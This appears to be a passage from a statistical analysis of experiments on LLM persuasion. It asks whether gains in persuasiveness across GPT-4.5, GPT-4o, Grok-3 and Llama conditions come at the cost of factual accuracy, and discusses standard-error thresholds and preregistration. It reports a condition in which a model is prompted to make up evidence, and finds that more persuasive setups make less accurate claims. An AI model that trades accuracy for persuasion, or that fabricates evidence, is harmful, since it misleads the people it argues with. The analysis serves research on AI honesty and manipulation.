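Whether GPT-4.5 passes against the March GPT-4o, both with the information prompt, depends on the margin. GPT-4.5 leads by 10.0 points in accuracy (lower 95 percent bound 8.4) and by 0.14 points in persuasion (lower bound −1.3), so it would pass with a margin of 1.5 points but fail with a margin of 1. If the two are equally persuasive, the study would need about 3,200 people per condition, nearly five times as many as it had, to give GPT-4.5 an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 1.

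Researchers can reverse the test to show a real trade-off between two tested conditions, c and d. Condition c must then be clearly more persuasive than d and clearly less accurate.

Preregistration (publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data) matters here because there are so many possible claims. The 64 conditions form 2,016 pairs, and either member of a pair could dominate the other, so researchers could choose among 4,032 claims after seeing the results. A useful plan would specify a few pairs, the margin, the accuracy measure, and how to handle refusals and conversations without factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered tests of whether the information prompt helped the strongest models more than it helped the August GPT-4o, but they report no test of domination.

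### Which effects are too large to be noise

The table gives the size, in standard errors, of the main effects and comparisons from the UK experiment. Among 100 comparisons with no real difference, there is only about a 5 percent chance that even one would exceed 3.5 standard errors, so a result larger than that is unlikely to be noise even if someone picked it out afterwards.

| Comparison | Persuasion: points (standard errors) | Accuracy: points (standard errors) |
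|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o against August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.1 (7.4) | −12.5 (17.6) |
| Information prompt against others, GPT-4.5, Study 3 | +5.0 (7.6) | −9.8 (13) |
| Information prompt against others, Grok-3 | +2.8 (2.5) | −28.4 (20) |
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | +2.3 (10.6) | −2.2 (4.8) |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models, Study 3 | +0.8 (3.4) | −0.3 (0.8) |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 (1.2) | +4.9 (10.6) |
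| Prompt to make up evidence against information prompt, Llama 405B | −0.7 (1.4) | −2.5 (2.8) |

Sampling noise cannot explain the contrast between the two versions of GPT-4o or the effect of the information prompt on GPT-4.5, since both pass the test for a genuine trade-off between tested conditions by a wide margin. Noise also could not have produced a frontier this long. With 64 identical conditions of Study 3's size, the most persuasive and the most accurate would typically be only about 2 points apart on each axis. The frontier from GPT-4.5 with the information prompt to the August GPT-4o with other prompts spans 7 points of persuasion and 17 of accuracy, even though averaging over many conditions has made its estimates less noisy.

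The evidence on reward-model selection is less secure. For the Llama models, the loss of 2.2 points of accuracy is too large to be sampling noise, but it is small enough that the checker could have caused it by making more errors on the selected replies, for example if their facts were slightly harder to trace. For commercial models, the gain in persuasion just misses the strict threshold and there is no detectable loss of accuracy. Grok-3's gain from the information prompt also misses the threshold, so its estimated loss of about 10 points of accuracy per point of persuasion is very uncertain. The gain could be between 0.6 and 5.0 points, so the loss per point could be anywhere from 6 to 47.

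Outside the UK experiment, when Costello and colleagues required a model arguing for conspiracy theories to be truthful, its effect fell by 7.35 points. The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though differences between the separately recruited samples might explain the drop. GPT-5.6 was about 12 points more accurate than the August GPT-4o, a gap far too large to be sampling noise. But it was only 2.2 points more persuasive, which is about two standard errors even before allowing for drift and the choice of issues.
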